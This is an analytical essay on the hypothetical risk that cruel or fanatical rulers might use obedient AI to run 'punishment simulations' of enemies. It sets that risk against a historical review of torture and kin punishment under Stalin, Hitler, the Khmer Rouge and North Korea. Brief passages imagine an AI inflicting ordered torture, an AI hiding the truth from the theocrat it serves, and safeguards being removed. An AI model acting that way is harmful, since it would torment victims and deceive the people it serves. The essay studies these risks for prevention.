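# Vengeful regimes and malevolent leaders as possible builders of punishment simulations

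## What a punishment simulation would be, and the argument that cruel rulers might build one

A punishment simulation is a computer process run to make a simulated person suffer for something that they, or someone they stand for, supposedly did. None is known to exist. The idea appears in work on the long-term future by writers who consider how advanced technology might cause suffering on a very large scale. Some of them worry in particular about what a cruel or vengeful ruler would do with such technology.

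In one imagined case, a ruler wins a power struggle and condemns the defeated rival to death. Before the execution, technicians scan the rival's brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings in software. The ruler has them run that software in a simulated cell, where an AI system inflicts whatever punishment the ruler orders. The simulation is still running years after the rival's death. When the simulated prisoner stops responding, the system loads an earlier saved copy and begins again.

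The prisoner in the cell is a digital mind, meaning a mind that runs on a computer. Philosophers and scientists dispute whether such a mind could feel anything. If it could not, the ruler would be tormenting nobody, but the program would still be a punishment simulation, because the term is defined by the intent of the person running it. This digital mind is also a whole brain emulation, because it reproduces how one particular brain worked, based on a scan of that brain. Making one is commonly called "mind uploading". If the rival had died in exile before anyone could take a scan, the ruler's staff would have had to work from letters, video and the testimony of acquaintances. A simulated person made that way is a reconstruction, and it might be a poor likeness.

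The AI system running the simulation matters too, because torture on any scale has needed guards, interrogators and clerks, and some of them refuse or tell others what is happening. An intent-aligned AI reliably does what the person in charge of it wants, whatever that is. AI safety researchers usually speak of alignment as something to achieve, but an AI aligned with a cruel ruler would carry out an order to torture.

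A suffering risk, or "s-risk", is a possible future with suffering on a far larger scale than any so far. Punishing one prisoner in one cell would be horrific but would not qualify. David Althaus, who co-wrote both of the main essays behind the argument, denied in a comment thread on the second essay that even the suffering of all wild animals on Earth today would qualify. A ruler's private vendetta could reach that scale through software, because people can copy a program and a fast enough machine could run a mind faster than life. At a thousand times normal speed, a mind would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and a million copies would together experience a billion. Nobody knows whether hardware will ever run human minds at such speeds or in such numbers, so these figures only illustrate how computers could increase the scale of suffering.

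### The five premises

To get from an imagined case to a reason for concern, one has to believe something like the following:

1. Some regimes have made their enemies suffer beyond anything that keeping control required.
2. People who want others to suffer reach supreme power more often than chance would have it.
3. Such a person could come to control advanced AI.
4. The wish to punish would carry over from living people to simulated ones.
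5. The wish would outlast victory, and nothing would effectively restrain it.

The argument doesn't strictly need the historical claims at the top of the list. Past cruelty and the rise of cruel people make a punishment simulation more likely, but a single cruel ruler with the right machine would be enough, even if that ruler were the first of the kind. The ruler must, however, control AI, extend their cruelty to simulated people, and have a lasting, unrestrained wish to punish. If any one of these conditions fails, there is no punishment simulation, or only a short one.

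### Where the argument comes from

The argument goes back to April 2020, when Althaus and Baumann asked in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* what people like Hitler, Mao and Stalin could do to the long-term future. They define malevolent people as those who show clear signs of at least some strongly elevated "dark tetrad" traits, which are Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism (pleasure in the suffering of others). They treat both malevolence and these traits as matters of degree, since many people enjoy a political opponent's minor mishap but very few enjoy watching torture.

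They then list ways malevolent people could do lasting damage. Such people take more risks, so they might skip precautions and build an AI that nobody controls. They are also more willing to make threats and carry them out. With advanced technology, a sadist in power might cause unprecedented suffering. A malevolent individual or inner circle might also take lasting control of the whole Earth. To illustrate this last danger, they ask the reader to imagine Hitler or Stalin with mind uploading and an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities). There would then be "nobody left to keep any sadistic tendencies of the dictator in check".

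In that passage, the dictator uses uploading to become immortal. The passage does not describe uploading the dictator's enemies, so anyone who uses it as an argument about punishment simulations has to add that step. Althaus and Baumann describe specific scenarios as necessarily speculative.

Althaus returned to the subject in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay whose authors also include Clare Harris and which was online by late February 2026. The essay attributes the danger more to belief than to personality. It defines ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and readiness to use any means. Many fanatics also hold an extreme form of retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Ordinary retributivists want to punish a fairly small number of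 people for a limited time, but a fanatic may accept no limit on how many people are punished or for how long.

Althaus and colleagues describe something much closer to the imagined cell than the 2020 essay did. They write that advanced AI could let fanatics inflict extreme suffering on perceived enemies, potentially forever and at fairly small cost, and they discuss why a believer might build a "technological hell". They know of no serious theologian who has ever recommended one. They first thought the scenario far-fetched, but took it more seriously after an online survey in six countries. Depending on the country, between about a tenth and a quarter of respondents consistently favoured creating a hell for evil people. They warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable and may not reflect anything people would act on.

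The change of emphasis matters because sadism is a rare temperament, while a fanatic may commit atrocities out of sincere moral conviction and can recruit others who share it. The essay also argues that satisfying moral desires tends to take more resources than satisfying selfish ones, so a ruler who punishes for pleasure might be content with far fewer victims than one who punishes on principle.

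### What rests on evidence

The evidence is best for past cruelty, because historians can document what regimes did to their prisoners, but motives are harder to establish. Althaus and colleagues grant that deterrence, the extraction of information and social control explain a good deal of the torture in the Nazi camps, the Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng. They say only that its intensity "often seemed to exceed" what those purposes needed. Their caution is appropriate, because an official who tortures more than control requires may want the victim to suffer or may just misjudge how much is needed.

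A list of famous tyrants is limited evidence that people with malevolent traits reach the top unusually often, because it does not show how many rulers there were or how common the same traits were among everyone else. Althaus and Baumann say that people with raised malevolent traits "might even be overrepresented" among leaders, but they add that historians and journalists probably notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in leaders who did good. They also name rulers who came to power in fairly autocratic systems and governed comparatively well, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew. Psychologists have tried to measure such traits in leaders more directly, with mixed success.

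The idea that a cruel ruler could control advanced AI is a forecast, but cruel people have captured powerful states before. The new possibility is an AI-enabled coup, in which AI replaces the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a usurper once needed. Althaus and colleagues regard the regimes in Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly fanatical, and think such regimes have almost no chance of catching up with the leading AI developers. The three countries currently produce about 0.5% of world GDP in total. A cruel ruler would more likely get the best AI by stealing it or by taking power in a country that already has it.

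The idea that cruel rulers would also punish simulated people is conjecture, because no ruler has ever had a digital mind to punish. The available evidence is by analogy, from what regimes have done to corpses and images, and from surveys like the one above. Telling a pollster that hell ought to exist is weak evidence that someone would commission one.

The evidence is mixed on whether a ruler's wish to punish could be lasting and unrestrained. Subjects of the most totalitarian regimes have had little success in stopping them. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and it took foreign armies to remove the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. But death or invasion did end all four reigns, and for the argument to hold, a ruler would have to escape both. Life extension or emulation would have to keep the ruler alive, and weapons that favour the defender, or indifference abroad, would have to keep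 foreign armies out. The argument also depends on whether digital minds can feel, since a simulation of minds that cannot feel would have no victims. If they can feel but outsiders remain unsure, the essay lists that doubt as a reason outsiders might leave the ruler alone.

The joint probability of a chain of premises like this falls quickly. Someone who gave each of the three forward-looking premises a one-in-ten chance, and treated them as independent, would get one in a thousand. But they are probably not independent. The ruthlessness that helps a person seize an AI system may also keep the punishment going, which would make the joint probability higher than the product. Althaus and colleagues accept that any specific catastrophic scenario tends to be unlikely. They care about this family of scenarios because of how bad the outcomes would be, which can justify concern even at a low probability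 but isn't evidence that the probability is higher.

### Why obedient AI could be worse than disobedient AI

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* claims that the very worst futures may come from intent-aligned AI in the wrong hands. Such an AI does what its operators intend, so if they valued pain, it would work to produce it. Most discussion of AI catastrophe instead concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend. The stock example is a machine that turns everything into paperclips, which might kill everyone, but keeping people in pain would not serve its goal.

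Althaus had already raised this concern in an earlier sketch, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. A "long reflection" is a period of careful deliberation before humanity does anything irreversible. The sketch quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on who should steer the future: "Presumably some human hearts would be bad drivers, too? Like, I dunno, Stalin?" It also quotes a 2023 podcast interview in which the AI strategist Holden Karnofsky rejected the idea that everything will be fine once AI does what people want. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a head of state with bad values to turn nice after becoming more powerful or becoming an upload. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that "aligned" can mean two very different things, that an AI behaves like a good employee or that it acts on correct values, and the concern here involves only the first.

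Today most suffering and death comes from disease, hunger and age, which nobody intends. The claim assumes that as technology gives people more control over nature, the state of the world will depend more on what the powerful want. Others can then negotiate with people who cause suffering only as a by-product. Althaus gives the example of people who love wild ecosystems. They do not want the animals to suffer, so they might accept a version of nature without the pain, particularly if someone paid them. Such a bargain is not possible with someone who wants the suffering itself.

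An AI that did what a cruel ruler would want after learning more and thinking longer, instead of carrying out his orders, might not prevent his cruelty. Althaus and colleagues test this idea on an invented theocrat who obtains superintelligent AI in 2040, after a career of torture and executions. Everything in his life suggests that he cares more about enforcing his reading of scripture than about finding out whether it is true, and learning that it was false would take away the meaning of all he had done. An AI acting in his interests might well not tell him, and rearrange the world to match his beliefs. This argument is persuasive for that man but less so for others, since Althaus concedes in the earlier sketch that some people with malevolent traits dislike their own urges and would remove them if they could. Training the AI on fixed principles is safer, provided that someone decent picks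 them.

The claim also concerns only the worst outcomes, not the most likely ones, and it assumes that disobedient AI would be merely indifferent, which is not certain. A misaligned system might pick up fanatical or spiteful values from its makers, or it might turn out kinder than they are. Developers can also build AI that is not fully obedient. Many current models refuse some harmful requests, and a ruler who wanted a punishment simulation would need a system without such refusals, or engineers willing to remove them. If malevolent people really are more inclined to ignore warning signs and skip precautions, as the 2020 essay suggests, they are also more likely to end up with an AI that does not obey them.

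## Torture of opponents: control, retribution and pleasure

The claim that past regimes made their enemies suffer more than was needed to control them is about motive, and one beating can have several motives. A state may torture to get information or a confession, or to frighten everyone who hears about it. Its officials may believe that the prisoner deserves to suffer, which makes the torture retribution, or someone in the chain of command may enjoy it.

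A ruler's motive for torture matters for punishment simulations because it affects how long the ruler would want the suffering to last. Rulers who torture for confessions have no reason to continue once they have them. Rulers who torture to spread fear need a living audience that knows and cares about the suffering. Rulers who torture for retribution or enjoyment want the suffering itself, so they could want it to continue after every enemy has lost and nobody is watching.

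The people involved may also have different motives. A dictator may want names, while the police chief wants to please the dictator and the interrogator enjoys the work. The ruler's own wishes matter most here, because an obedient AI would not add cruelty that nobody ordered, as sadistic guards might. Historians can look only for indirect evidence of those wishes.

| Purpose | Evidence that would point to it | How that evidence can mislead |
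|---|---|---|
| Information or confession | Orders or manuals that tie torture to answers; torture that stops once the interrogator is satisfied | Officials tend to put respectable reasons on paper |
| Frightening others | Publicity, such as filmed trials or bodies on display | Rumours about a secret prison frighten people too |
| Retribution | Pain or degradation after the verdict, in proportion to the offence and not to what the prisoner knows | A degrading execution may also be a warning |
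| Enjoyment | A ruler who watches, or who asks for films and details that have no other use | Witnesses may hate the ruler, or want to protect him or themselves |

### Stalin's Great Terror

Between the summer of 1937 and November 1938, the Soviet secret police, the NKVD, arrested about 1.5 million people and shot some 700,000 of them. The largest operation of this Great Terror began with Order No. 00447, which the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved at the end of July 1937. *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Marc Jansen and Nikita Petrov's (2002) biography of the NKVD chief Nikolai Yezhov, gives the order's original targets as 75,950 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison. Regional officials could and did ask for higher quotas. Omsk province started with an execution quota of 1,000 and had condemned 11,050 people to death by December. By the end of the operation, three-man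 panels called troikas had sentenced 767,397 people under the order, 386,798 of them to death.

The police needed evidence against all these people, and they got it mostly by torture. In *Stalin*, Oleg Khlevniuk (2015) describes testimony against others as a major goal of interrogation. Most of what the prisoners confessed was untrue, but each round of confessions gave the police grounds to arrest new suspects, who then supplied further names.

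No written order to torture survives from the Terror itself, according to Oxford University Press's OUPblog. The best evidence of who authorised it is a January 1939 telegram, *On Applying Physical Pressure to Prisoners*, in which Stalin (1939) told regional party and police chiefs that the party's Central Committee had permitted "physical pressure" since 1937. He restricted it to "blatant enemies of the people" who refused for months to give evidence or name their co-conspirators. He admitted that some officials had turned the exception into a rule and used it on honest people. Those officials had been punished, he said, but the method remained "perfectly appropriate and desirable".

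The only purpose Stalin gives for torture in the telegram is to make prisoners talk. He does not write that they deserve pain, although in his account being an enemy makes someone eligible for it. According to OUPblog, he wrote the note to stop the regime's purge of the NKVD from destroying the agency, so he had reason to give the justification that would sound best to party officials. The writer Grover Furr has challenged the telegram's authenticity and describes the copy as typed and unsigned, but Jansen and Petrov treat it as genuine.

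Stalin's notes on police papers are more revealing, because he wrote them for very few readers. In one that Khlevniuk prints, he instructed, "Beat Unshlikht for not naming the Polish agents for each region". In another, he asked Yezhov whether an uncooperative prisoner was in a prison or a hotel, and whether it was not time to "squeeze this gentleman". In both he wanted answers. But in December 1937 he wrote "beat, beat!" next to the name of M. I. Baranov, and elsewhere he ordered the police to beat a German, Valter, without mentioning anything Valter was refusing to reveal. These notes may be shorthand for the same demand, or Stalin may just have been angry.

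Althaus and Baumann, citing the political scientist Betty Glad, write that Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. His orders in the notes above are much less detailed. He named a person and ordered a beating, but left the method to the police.

Stalin also had a routine opportunity to decide how his enemies would suffer. Before many political trials, the NKVD sent him lists of defendants with proposed sentences. *"The Lists" of Extrajudicial Convictions in the Period 1937-1938* (Rachinsky, 2019) counts 383 surviving lists from those two years, with 43,634 names. Stalin signed his approval on 357 of the lists. The trials that followed usually took five to ten minutes. The lists had three categories of punishment: shooting, ten years in a camp and, very rarely, eight years in prison. Stalin and his colleagues sometimes crossed out a name or changed a category, but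 the lists had no category for a slow or painful death.

The executions were quick and secret. A police official from Tyumen later described a shot to the back of the head in a basement room, followed by a second to the temple. In Western Siberia the regional chief told his men to choose burial places in advance and, at any site in a wood, to cut away the turf so they could put it back afterwards. The regime does not seem to have wanted its enemies to die in agony or the public to see them die.

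Stalin does not seem to have wanted to watch torture or executions himself, and Simon Sebag Montefiore writes in *Stalin: The Court of the Red Tsar* that Stalin never attended either. But he laughed when someone mimed the last moments of Grigory Zinoviev, a former ally whom a Moscow court had condemned to death in 1936. This is some evidence that he took pleasure in a rival's destruction, though he enjoyed it as a story afterwards and did not have the death made longer or worse for his entertainment.

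Khlevniuk finds both rage and fear behind the Terror. The trade commissar Arkady Rozengolts said that by 1937 Stalin would fall into "a mad fit of rage" over papers he had once signed calmly, although this statement comes from Rozengolts's own police file. Stalin also expected a war in which former oppositionists, dispossessed peasants and ethnic minorities with ties abroad would join the invader as a "fifth column", and he meant to destroy them first. Baberowski, another historian of Stalinism, calls Stalin a psychopath but thinks he used violence only to keep power. Baberowski adds that what mattered to Stalin was having others recognise his power over life and death, which sounds closer to personal satisfaction than the word "control" suggests.

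The documents show Stalin ordering torture, reading the results and defending the practice to his officials. They are consistent with him wanting his enemies to talk and then wanting them dead. Anger probably played a part in some of the beatings, but there is little sign that he wanted anyone's suffering to last.

### The plotters of July 1944

On 20 July 1944 a German officer, Claus von Stauffenberg, left a bomb under a table at Hitler's headquarters, but Hitler survived. The army shot Stauffenberg and three others in a Berlin courtyard, and on 7 and 8 August the People's Court, a Nazi political court, tried eight more. Executioners hanged them at Plötzensee prison on the day of the verdict. About 200 people eventually died for the plot.

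Althaus and Baumann present these executions as an example of Hitler's personal sadism. They write that Hitler specifically ordered the plotters hanged from piano wire, that a crew filmed their agony, and that he "had it shown over and over again". The claim about repeated showings comes from Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, via John Toland's 1976 biography.

Much of this story is doubtful. TracesOfWar's *Execution of the conspirators of July 20, 1944*, a review of the evidence on a Second World War website, finds it very unlikely that piano wire was used, because a member of the prison staff remembered short, thin cords. Johannes Tuchel, the head of Berlin's memorial to the German resistance, describes a rail with eight to ten hooks, which the prison had installed in 1942 for other executions. These were not meat hooks, a detail that may come from Hitler's wish, reported by his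 attendant Heinz Linge, to see the men "hanging like slaughtered cattle". There is also no evidence that anyone took twenty minutes to die. Heinz Sasse, who filmed the hangings, said that death came very soon, though his role means he was not a neutral witness.

The film probably existed, but it disappeared at the end of the war and has never been recovered. Speer told *Playboy* in June 1971 that Hitler watched it repeatedly, a claim he had not made in his books. He also described finding photographs of the executions on the map table at headquarters, and seeing SS men and civilians go into the cinema there on the evening of the screening. Nicolaus von Below, an adjutant who was with Hitler almost constantly, said Hitler hardly looked even at the photographs. The historian Ian Kershaw considers the witnesses contradictory and the question unresolved. Historians generally treat Speer's recollections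 with suspicion, and Below may have wanted to protect a man he had served for years.

There is good evidence that the hangings were retribution, even without the film. The executioners could not have been after information, because the court had finished with the eight men. Hitler had them hanged in prison clothes instead of their uniforms, which officers would have felt as a disgrace, and this suggests that he wanted to degrade them as well as kill them. If SS men and other followers did watch the film, it may also have served as a warning to them. No one knows whether Hitler enjoyed watching the plotters die, and the claim that the film was screened repeatedly comes from one unreliable witness.

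### S-21

S-21 was the most important security prison of the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled Cambodia from 1975. It operated until 7 January 1979, for most of that time in a former school at Tuol Sleng in Phnom Penh. Kaing Guek Eav, known as Duch, chaired it from March 1976. The Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a UN-backed tribunal, later convicted him. In the verdict summary read out at his appeal (ECCC, 2012), the judges attributed at least 12,272 executions to the system he ran and found that most of the victims had also suffered systematic torture.

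According to the staff's interrogation manual, the official purpose of torture was to get answers from prisoners, and it was "not done for fun". Its writers also warned that rage at the enemy could make an interrogator lose control. These warnings imply that some interrogators were losing their tempers or enjoying the torture, but the people in charge treated this as a fault.

Other rules at the prison had the same purpose. The ECCC's *S-21 Security Centre* reproduces part of an indictment from a later case, so some of its contents are allegations, not findings. It describes three methods that Duch introduced. The "cold" method relied on propaganda, without insults or violence. The "hot" method allowed insults, beatings and other torture that the regulations permitted. "Chewing" was mostly gentle persuasion, though interrogators could also use violence. Duch listed four authorised techniques: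 blows, electric shocks, a plastic bag over the head and water in the nose. Staff who let a prisoner die or commit suicide before interrogation were considered traitors, but S-21 had no further use for prisoners once they had confessed.

Interrogators at S-21 often continued after a prisoner had confessed. This is weak evidence that they wanted something other than a confession, because a first confession was often not enough. Prisoners had to give precise details and name other traitors, and interrogators could make them rewrite the text several times until it was "satisfactory". According to the Documentation Center of Cambodia (DC-Cam), the police then arrested the supposed accomplices and tortured them for more names. Duch admitted that every prisoner was going to die and that he knew the confessions he sent to his superiors were fabrications.

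Some of the cruelty is harder to explain as interrogation. Interrogators forced prisoners to pay homage to images of dogs with the head of Ho Chi Minh or Lyndon Johnson, tore out fingernails and made some prisoners drink their own urine. Duch maintained that the rules forbade some of these practices, but the film-maker who questions him in Longreads' *Interview with a Torturer* (2015) accuses him of authorising needles under the fingernails and the forced eating of excrement. The South China Morning Post's *Khmer Rouge jailer awaits judgment day* also reports that prisoners were operated on without anaesthetic and that staff drained prisoners' blood for transfusions.

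Not all of this shows that anyone wanted the prisoners to suffer. A medic who takes a prisoner's blood for a transfusion is treating the prisoner as a supply of blood. One man in the Longreads interview described the inmates as "half human and half corpse", soulless like animals, so that nobody was afraid to hurt them. The historian David Chandler similarly attributes the violence to a culture of obedience and a habit of turning victims into "others", according to University of California Press' summary of his book on the prison, *Voices from S-21*. Such contempt makes cruelty easier without making it a goal. Retribution, by contrast, requires seeing the victim as enough of a person to deserve punishment, and the humiliation with the dogs fits that better than the blood-taking does.

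There is less evidence about the leadership than about the prison. Duch reported first to Son Sen, who had appointed him, and then, from August 1977, to Nuon Chea, the party's second-in-command. His superiors gave specific instructions about the use of violence on important prisoners. They had a reason to want names because they feared treason in their own ranks. Of the entries on the prisoner list, 5,609 are former members of the regime's army and 4,371 are party officials. So leaders close to the top directed some of the torture, but this evidence doesn't show whether Pol Pot, who led the regime, took any satisfaction in it.

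### When cruelty exceeds its use

The argument that the cruelty went beyond what was useful is strongest where the torturers knew that the answers were worthless. Duch passed on confessions he knew to be false, from people who would die whatever they wrote. In the Soviet case, investigators decided what a prisoner would confess, and Yezhov and his deputy Mikhail Frinovsky edited the text afterwards, usually without seeing the prisoner. The state learned nothing from these confessions because its own officials had made them up. The troikas hardly needed the confessions either. The Tyumen official recalled presenting them with 50 or 60 cases in an hour, and they did not examine the crimes.

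But officials may need a confession even when it is worthless. A party commission reported in January 1939 that an NKVD investigator often had to get several dozen confessions in 24 hours. Regional chiefs competed over arrests. *Apogee*, the next chapter of Jansen and Petrov's book, describes a conference in January 1938 where the chiefs announced "astronomic" totals and Yezhov praised those with the highest. About ten days later, Yuly Kaganovich asked Stalin and Yezhov for a larger quota of arrests and executions in the Gorky region, in a telegram held by the Bukovsky Archives. Under that kind of pressure, officials torture because it gets confessions quickly, even if none of them wants the victims to suffer.

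Interrogators were also afraid, and at S-21 they had good reason not to look lenient, because the prison locked up at least 156 of its own staff, some apparently for no serious offence. Nobody supervised the torturers very closely. Frinovsky testified that interrogators in several Soviet provinces had killed prisoners and then disguised the deaths as troika sentences. Yezhov's bodyguard said Yezhov would get drunk and go to Lefortovo prison to question people.

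Yezhov may have been more than a frightened subordinate. After Stalin's death, Khrushchev told colleagues that he had once noticed spots of blood on Yezhov's clothes, and that Yezhov had said one could be proud of them because it was the blood of enemies of the revolution. If the story is true, Yezhov took satisfaction in the violence and was not only filling quotas. But the story is second-hand, and most of the other testimony comes from NKVD men under arrest. Khlevniuk notes that their successors beat evidence against Yezhov out of his subordinates, as Yezhov's men had done to build the case against his predecessor. These witnesses also had good reason to blame their superiors.

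Deterrence could explain some of the remaining excess. A regime that wants people to be afraid may torture more than interrogation requires, because pointless cruelty is more frightening. The secrecy of the Soviet executions counts only partly against this explanation, since the police could not hide the disappearance of so many people. Khlevniuk considers fear a fairly effective way to keep the population quiet.

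These explanations fit the men who carried out the torture better than they fit Stalin. He imposed the quotas and allowed officials to exceed them. Khlevniuk reports that in twenty months Stalin received about 15,000 special reports from the secret police, usually with interrogation transcripts attached, and that Yezhov spent some 850 hours in Stalin's office during 1937 and 1938. Khlevniuk also rejects the theory that overzealous local officials caused the Terror, because the large operations rarely deviated from Stalin's orders. Stalin knew about the torture and allowed it, and there is no evidence that he felt remorse or pity.

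Still, being indifferent to people's suffering is different from wanting it. An indifferent ruler is extremely dangerous to anyone in the way, but has no motive to pay for a simulation that produces only suffering.

The same distinction applies to Saydnaya, the Syrian military prison outside Damascus that rebels opened when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Survivors can testify to what the guards did to them, but their testimony cannot establish what Assad wanted. Investigators would need evidence like Stalin's notes, such as an instruction from Assad about a particular prisoner or proof that he asked to hear how prisoners suffered. Interrogation files showing that guards tortured people from whom nobody wanted an answer would also help, though the cruelty might still have come from the guards or their commanders rather than Assad.

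These regimes generally killed the enemies they feared most, which is further evidence about what they wanted. A ruler who cared most about making enemies suffer could have kept them alive for years. Order No. 00447 told the police to shoot the people classed as most hostile and send the others to camps or prisons for eight to ten years. The July plotters died within hours of their sentence, and S-21 killed nearly everyone it held. I would not make too much of this pattern, since death was the heaviest penalty available, a living enemy can escape or become a rallying point, and none of these rulers ever had a prisoner who could neither escape nor die.

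## Punishment of families

Stalin, Hitler and the Kim family in North Korea also punished people whom nobody had accused of anything, because the police had accused a husband, a father or an uncle. This practice is called kin punishment. It matters to the argument about punishment simulations mainly because it increases the number of victims. A ruler who punishes families has several times as many victims as one who punishes only enemies, and the total can rise with each birth.

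A ruler may punish a target's relatives for three different reasons. The first is to use them as hostages, since someone who would risk their own life may not risk a child's. This threat works only on people who know about it, and it gives the ruler a motive to release the hostages if the target behaves. The second is to prevent revenge. A widow can spread complaints and a son can grow up with a grudge, so the ruler removes them as a precaution, which requires neither publicity nor pain. The third, and the closest to retribution, is a belief that guilt passes through blood. On that view, relatives can do nothing to clear themselves, and their unborn children are guilty too.

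Whom a regime spares can suggest why it punishes families. A ruler who really believed that guilt is inherited would punish an offender's baby but spare his wife, who is not a blood relation. If the ruler feared revenge, he would worry more about a grown son than a grandmother.

### The wives of "traitors"

The NKVD's Order No. 00486 took effect on 15 August 1937, about two weeks after the Politburo approved the quotas for mass arrests and shootings. According to the University of Gloucestershire's *Arrest of Wives* (2017), it applied to the legal and common-law wives of convicted "enemies and traitors", to some women who had already divorced them, and to their children over 15. The penalty was five to eight years in a labour camp.

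The order exempted a wife who had denounced her husband, if her information had led to his arrest. The exemption makes sense as an incentive to inform, but not as a judgement that guilt is inherited. Decades later, Vyacheslav Molotov, who headed the Soviet government during the Terror, told the writer Felix Chuev that the families had to be isolated because they would otherwise have spread complaints. His explanation reflects a mild form of the fear that relatives will seek revenge.

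Stalin sounded more violent in private. Georgi Dimitrov, who ran the Moscow-based organisation of foreign communist parties, recorded in his diary that on 7 November 1937 Stalin toasted the destruction of all enemies and their kin. The toast may have expressed hatred, but it was also a threat to the guests, who were senior officials with families of their own.

The police sent younger children to homes run by the NKVD unless a relative, neighbour or friend took them in. Many people were too frightened, because they might be identified with an "enemy of the people". But some nannies looked after the children for years, often without any money, and adopted them if the mother never came back. Babies went to the camps with their mothers.

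The arrests lasted fourteen months. According to a memorandum sent to Stalin in October 1938, more than 18,000 wives had been arrested, including 3,000 from Moscow and 1,500 from Leningrad. The memorandum recommended stopping because of the pressure on the security services. A new order ended the arrests on 17 October and told the police to arrest only women they suspected of offences of their own.

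The 18,000 wives arrested equal little more than 1% of the roughly 1.5 million people whom the NKVD arrested in the Terror. The comparison is rough, because the order did not cover the families of everyone arrested. Many relatives who stayed free still suffered. According to the University of Gloucestershire page, officials evicted families from their flats, some women lost their jobs, and the Komsomol, the communist youth league, expelled children who needed membership to go on to university. But the regime stopped arresting wives to reduce the workload of its police, which it probably would not have done if it had been bent on making them suffer.

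### *Sippenhaft* and the Stauffenberg children

In Germany the regime punished the families of the July 1944 plotters under *Sippenhaft*, roughly "kin liability", while its courts were still sentencing the plotters to hang. Five days after the plotters' bomb went off, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, told a gathering of army officers that *Sippenhaft* was an old Germanic law. A traitor's blood was bad, he said, "and it will be exterminated". On 30 July he met Hitler and Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, and his notes show approval for the arrest of the Stauffenberg family.

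The practice was illegal even in the Third Reich, according to the Buchenwald Memorial, and before the plot the regime had used it only in individual cases, such as against the families of deserters. In July and August 1944 the Gestapo detained more than 140 people from more than 30 families. *Sippenhaft, Terror and Fear in Nazi Germany* (Loeffel, 2007) cites an estimate of 180 prisoners connected with the plot. The prisoners included grandparents, parents-in-law and babies a few weeks old. The police also seized nearly fifty relatives of men in the League of German Officers, a group of prisoners of war who made anti-Nazi propaganda for the Soviet Union.

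Officials in Berlin had a children's home at Bad Sachsa cleared for up to 200 children. It held 44 at its peak, including the Stauffenberg brothers' children. The German Resistance Memorial Center's *Our true identity was to be destroyed* describes how the children received new first names and surnames. Staff often separated siblings and forbade the use of real names. Police arrested Claus von Stauffenberg's wife Nina while she was pregnant, and she gave birth to their fifth child in custody on 27 January 1945, according to Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg's *D7 Folgen des Attentats*, a set of German teaching materials.

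The authorities probably meant to put the youngest children up for adoption and send the older ones to Nazi boarding schools. This plan is hard to reconcile with Himmler's speech about blood. Anyone who believed that treason was in the blood would not have expected a new surname to remove it, or wanted these children in loyal German homes or elite schools. The plan looks more like an attempt to make the families disappear as families. The arrest of parents-in-law doesn't fit the blood theory either.

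In late September the Gestapo began taking children back to mothers who had come out of prison. The German Resistance Memorial Center says this was because the regime no longer needed the children to put pressure on their fathers. That can't be the whole explanation, since many of the fathers were already dead, though it could apply to those whom the Gestapo was still questioning or who were in Soviet captivity. Eighteen children remained at the end of October. In April 1945 the authorities tried to move those still there to the Buchenwald concentration camp, but an air raid had cut the railway, and American troops reached the town on 12 April. Many of the children did not see their mothers again until that summer or autumn.

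The arrests were inconsistent from the beginning. Loeffel found that the police took no action against the families of Helmuth James von Moltke, Wilhelm Canaris or Hans Oster, all leading figures in the resistance. Of six conspirators he names from a trial on 30 August, only two seem to have had relatives arrested. Three days before that trial, Himmler had put an SS general in charge of paying maintenance to the families of executed men. Most of the plotters' wives were free by October, and the Gestapo even returned a house to one widow who cited her prenuptial agreement.

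A regional party leader wrote several letters to Berlin to get an 85-year-old Stauffenberg arrested, without hard evidence against him. The man died in solitary confinement that November. Most of the League members' relatives stayed in concentration camps until the Allies arrived. Yet the League kept growing, to more than 4,000 officers by its own count, and the regime seems to have left the newer members' families alone.

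Loeffel thinks the leadership became afraid to keep arresting German women and children, although he admits this is very hard to prove. Well-connected people were complaining, including the finance minister, an admiral and the widow of Grand Admiral von Tirpitz, who all wrote letters asking for the release of relatives.

The threats continued after the arrests stopped. An order of 2 August 1944 warned soldiers that anyone who served the enemy forfeited his own life and his family's. In November the high command extended family liability to deserters, but Himmler had to approve every case personally, and he rarely seems to have done so for soldiers from Germany proper. Soldiers from annexed or occupied regions such as Alsace and Luxembourg fared worse. Loeffel cites a sample of 3,001 Austrian military court cases, of which 35 had a possible connection with *Sippenhaft*.

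Much of the fear came from rumour instead. Colonel Wilck, who commanded the defence of Aachen, told his American interrogators that he had fought on out of fear for his family, and that he had definite knowledge that the regime had executed the relatives of Field Marshal von Witzleben, one of the plotters. As far as Loeffel can tell, the police had not even arrested them. A false belief like Wilck's served the regime as well as a real execution would have, without the regime having to carry one out. But fear cannot have been the regime's only aim, because in December 1944 the head of the security police, Ernst Kaltenbrunner, tried to stop such stories from spreading. He circulated a memorandum to suppress "bloodthirsty fantasies" about murdered children and old women.

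### Three generations in North Korea

North Korea's system has lasted far longer than either of these. A commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in 2014 that the country had run political prison camps continuously since the late 1950s. When the leadership purged someone, it often also sent the person's parents, spouse, siblings and children of any age to the camps. For "class enemies" such as former landowners, punishment extended to grandchildren. Basic training for camp guards included an instruction attributed to Kim Il-sung, the state's founder, that "their seed must be eliminated through three generations". Sources disagree on whether he first said it in 1958 or 1972.

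The security police seem to have decided which relatives to punish by household membership, as patriarchal custom defined it, although the word "seed" suggests guilt by blood. They usually spared a daughter who had already married, because they counted her as part of her husband's family, and a wife could sometimes avoid the camps by accepting an immediate forced divorce.

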